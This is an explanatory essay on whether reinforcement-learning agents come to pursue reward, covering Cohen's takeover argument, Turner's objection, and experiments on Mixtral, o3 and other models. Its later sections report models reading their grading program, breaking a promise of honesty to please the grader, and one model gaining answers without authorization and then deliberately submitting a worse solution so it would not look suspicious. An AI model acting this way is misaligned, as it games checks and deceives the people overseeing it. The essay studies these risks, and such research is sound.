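The proof shows that this problem is especially serious in new situations. Any model of the humans can be changed so that it maximizes reward after some event that has never happened before. The original and changed models have made identical predictions so far, so the data can't separate them. If the change adds 20 bits to the program's length, the changed model has about a millionth of the original's weight. The same change works for every model, so the Bayesian imitator must assign about a millionth of its probability to reward-maximizing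 behavior after the event. A fine-tuned agent can therefore switch to that behavior with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in its KL divergence from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, as the base model. The agent played a teacher in conversation with a student, whose lines Mixtral also wrote. Another program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohen and colleagues built the agent so that its total divergence could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because its agent had learned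 to get much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. A silent student counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5, and empty replies leave room for more replies and so more rewards. The agents used much of their budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more rewards. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence became more common at 20 nats and stayed about as common at 10. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

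| Comparison | More optimized teacher judged better | More optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than its 10-nat budget suggested, as the theory predicts. But they did not measure how often such conversations occur.

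The result is moderate evidence that a network can share this weakness of a Bayesian imitator, but it doesn't show that Mixtral weighs hypotheses by program length. A network that tends to repeat the most recent pattern would also assign high probability to more silence after silence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian. They also did not confirm the step in their argument where nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, and they consider both the base model and the fine-tuning too weak to validate the theory directly.

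*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But this posterior is a distribution over texts, so it doesn't supply the separate models of the demonstrator that the cautious imitator needs. It also favors silence if the base model makes silence likely enough and the reward for silence is high.

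Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base model instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns, so as long as the true model is one of them, that probability never exceeds the demonstrator's. Any policy that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, a policy within that limit can't do it either. However, the agent must sometimes stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because they don't know a practical way to approximate this imitator. They think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

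## The objection that trained networks need not pursue reward

A network could hold both the distal and the proximal model, see that an experiment would tell them apart, and have no interest in the result. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training will probably produce agents that care mainly about something other than reward. This claim directly challenges Cohen's theory, because Cohen's agents choose every action for the reward they expect from it.

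### What reward does during training

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a network's action probabilities directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the weights after an action as follows:

new weights = old weights + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that scales the change. Practical versions subtract a typical reward from R, so that actions followed by less than the typical reward become less likely.

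Suppose a cleaning robot puts a piece of trash in the bin half the time, its choice depends on a single weight, and the learning rate α is 0.1. With a standard formula for turning the weight into a probability, a reward of 1 for binning the trash raises the probability that it does so again from 50% to about 51.2%. A reward of 0 leaves the probability unchanged. The reward only scales the change to the weight, and the network need not receive it as an input. AIXI, by contrast, observes its reward at every step and plans to get more. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone to secure its reward, but does not think AIXI is the limit of any real system that people train.

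Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash away. Because the network is processing trash when the button is pressed, the updates strengthen whatever in it recognizes and grabs trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, the updates would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. It is not what Turner calls a reward optimizer, an agent that would reliably choose getting reward over doing the task if it could have only one.

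Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce reward optimizers, because training equally keeps whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for pursuing reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their overriding aim.

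Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that such an algorithm would force a person to cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. The guarantee doesn't apply to real agents, which can't try every action without soon destroying themselves. Turner concedes that a robot that hit the button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what the button does.

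Turner did not rule out reward optimizers. He conceded that intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some extent, and that training on many different tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since such thoughts are useful in every task. He had not analyzed systems that start from a pretrained language model. Turner added a note in September 2023 limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which train a policy without building a separate model of the environment to plan with. Cohen's idealized agents do plan with such a model, so the post does not contradict the theorems about them, but Turner disputes whether those theorems describe networks trained with these model-free methods.

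### Fifty tries at a new game

Cohen replied in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he reproduced part of a Twitter exchange with the critics. He granted that an agent could play superhuman chess, and so collect a lot of reward, while trying only to win at chess. He contrasted this with a task in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. On the first try it doesn't know what scores points. To do well over all 50, it has to watch its rewards, form hypotheses about what produces them, and act on the best one.

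His opponents answered that the agent could, like people, start with expectations about what counts as success and revise them for each game. Cohen said this was the same strategy in other words, because reward is the measure of success in these games. He concluded that an agent able to earn high reward in a wide variety of environments must be able to pursue reward deliberately. Once the agent found that this worked in games, he argued, it should at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too. Cohen thought this settled the matter and urged readers not to conclude that there were good arguments on both sides.

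The critics pointed out that people learn from reward in the brain but mostly don't devote their lives to it. Cohen replied that this is relevant only if people are pure reinforcement learners, with no goals from any other source, and that well-documented instincts show they are not. For example, many people remember feeling attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically. If some human goals come directly from genes, the fact that people pass up chances for more dopamine tells us little about an agent that learns only from reward.

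One reader objected that Cohen had misread the critics. Their theory also includes self-supervised learning, in which the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, and it gives the genome a role in building the circuits that deliver reward. This objection corrects Cohen's description of the theory but only partly answers his criticism, because an innate reward circuit is not the same as an innate goal. Attraction before any touch might be an innate goal, or it might result from a circuit that rewards the sight of certain people. Turner's account of the robot and the button doesn't depend on the human brain, so Cohen's criticism weakens the critics' analogy but doesn't affect their main argument.

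The same reader thought Cohen was defending a point nobody disputed. A monk can understand that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about. Likewise, an agent can work out where reward comes from without wanting the reward. It might pursue a high score in a video game because it likes games or is competitive.

Cohen answered that the agent's deeper reason for pursuing success makes no difference. If it learns from its rewards what success is and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimizing reward, and his first four assumptions hold. He compared this to predicting that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, which doesn't require knowing why he wanted to go in.

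### The step from games to everything else

The reader and Cohen accept that a capable agent can think of the proximal model and may have to pursue the score in a new game. They disagree about what happens outside the game. Cohen says the agent would find reward-seeking effective elsewhere, meaning that it would bring in more reward, but an agent that cares only about trash would have no reason to act on that finding.

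If a robot sometimes acts on thoughts about reward, and those actions earn more reward than its trash-collecting habits do, continued training will make reward-seeking more common. But if the button is out of reach and trash is the only source of reward, wanting reward and wanting to collect trash produce the same behavior, so the updates won't strongly favor either. The video-game argument is therefore strongest for agents that train on many unfamiliar tasks and can see their rewards.

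Cohen's Snowden comparison works for an agent that is already committed to getting reward, but not for one whose reason for pursuing reward disappears when cheating becomes possible. A player who loves competition chases points but may not want to edit the scoreboard. In the earlier sheet-of-paper example, the test had an expected gain of about 40 units of reward. A robot that values only trash in the bin gains nothing from the test and loses a step of work by running it. An agent's further reason for pursuing reward matters exactly when the proximal and distal models imply different actions.

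An AI with no interest in reward could still be dangerous. Turner quotes Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Pope called this "convergent powerseeking, not reward seeking". If Pope is right, people could lose control of the reward process even though Cohen is wrong about the motive.

### Inductive bias

Cohen's third assumption, that the agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model, is a separate issue. An agent with such a bias would never take the proximal model seriously, whereas Turner's robot knows what the button does.

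Cohen grants that the assumption probably fails for an agent that has only played chess. It could also fail for systems that search a small artificial world for useful results, such as AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. But people now choose those worlds because they can see which solutions would be valuable outside them. Cohen expects very advanced agents to be better than people at making that choice, so developers with real-world goals would have the agents act in the real world. He also expects developers to build agents on top of pretrained world models, which would already contain most of what the proximal model needs. An agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses, which would make it less capable.

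Besides the 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, Cohen gave a 10% chance that it fails for at least 75% and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. These figures overlap, since failing for at least 90% of agents also counts as failing for at least 35%. Subtracting each probability from the one before it gives the probabilities of separate ranges.

| Share of agents with a large bias against the proximal model | Cohen's credence |
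|---|---|
| Under 35% | 75% |
| 35% to under 75% | 15% |
| 75% to under 90% | 7% |
| 90% or more | 3% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the assumption fails for between 13% and 47% of these agents on average. Cohen made these figures deliberately optimistic, like his other credences, and warned readers not to treat them as his real beliefs. On his account, even if a large share of agents had the bias, that would not be enough for safety, because one agent without it could cause the catastrophe.

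None of these credences measures the chance that Turner is right. Cohen addressed Turner's objection under his first assumption, about forming hypotheses, and gave a 10% chance that this assumption fails for at least 5% of the agents. Someone persuaded by the monk example would put that chance much higher.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In 2022, neither side had a way to tell whether a trained network was pursuing reward or just doing things that earned it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The kind of model Turner described, which earns high reward without representing its grader, doesn't count as reward-seeking.

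They give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They train the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they give both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

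Earlier attempts that described only one party's preference had failed because models assumed the other parties would agree. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that European law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

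They then applied it to checkpoints, copies saved partway through training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, although the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

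In another test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
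| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. That makes the individual percentages hard to interpret, but the difference between the two conditions still reflects beliefs about the grader. The later checkpoint, at 9%, comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, since it usually gave up the task when it believed honesty would earn the reward.

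Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a large network pursue what it believes its grader rewards. They weaken the expectation that reward will be at most a minor motive, but they don't refute Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal. The measurements cover coding tasks and checkpoints without safety training, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This one failure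 to replicate doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on how developers train it.

### Variety in training

Whether training produces reward-seeking may depend on the number of different tasks. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model in which thinking about reward competes with skills that earn reward without it. A skill specific to one task gains strength only from that task, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can gain strength from all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Turner raised the same possibility in 2022, and it fits Cohen's example of a stream of unfamiliar games.

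Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. They hope such measurements will help settle disputes about why traits spread, which so far rest mostly on qualitative arguments. The same measurements could test whether reward-seeking learned in games spreads to other tasks, as Cohen expects, but they would not show whether a reward-seeking network would seize control of its reward.

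A trait also has to appear before training can strengthen it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which reward depended on the quality of an action, and a separate trait tended to accompany quality but did not affect reward. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to reproductive success, closely tracked the trait's level. If no action displayed the trait, its level could not change, even though the trait was correlated with reward. This is the reasoning behind Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach. Developers would find that advice hard to follow with language models, which can already reason about graders. Højmark and colleagues report that two o3 checkpoints showed reward-seeking in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to reveal it.

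### From pleasing the grader to controlling it

A model that writes code in the style its grader likes has not tried to take over the grader. Its behavior fits both a world model in which reward is the grader's approval and one in which reward is the number the grader's computer records. As with the box and the camera, only interference would distinguish the two, and the experiments with invented documents did not measure it.

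Other behavior comes closer to what Cohen's argument predicts. On some tests, o3 checkpoints looked for and read the program that graded them in up to a third of samples. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a version of Claude Mythos that obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cohen's argument predicts that agents far more capable than these would take lasting control of the grading process, which neither model did. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process only as something a reward-seeker might attempt "in the limit".

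In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, control of its reward from the start. After each answer, the model chose a number from 0 to 9, which the training program used as the answer's reward. Zhong repeated this 60 times with different random seeds, using questions mostly about the model itself. The resulting models had very different personalities. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

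This fits Turner's description of reward as reshaping a network, whether or not the network pursues it. The training program did not directly reward the model for choosing higher numbers, so the experiment did not test whether it would learn to maximize them. The model was also small, and Zhong calls the work a toy project. Since the model already had control, it had no need to take it from anyone.

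Whether a more capable model would try may depend on why it pleases its grader. Some models might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while others might seek it only to avoid retraining that would change their goals. A model that values approval could gain by controlling the grader, as in Cohen's argument. A model trying to avoid retraining could gain by escaping the grader's influence, which is closer to Pope's concern about the button. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these models, because both follow the grader's preferences as long as the grader has power over them.
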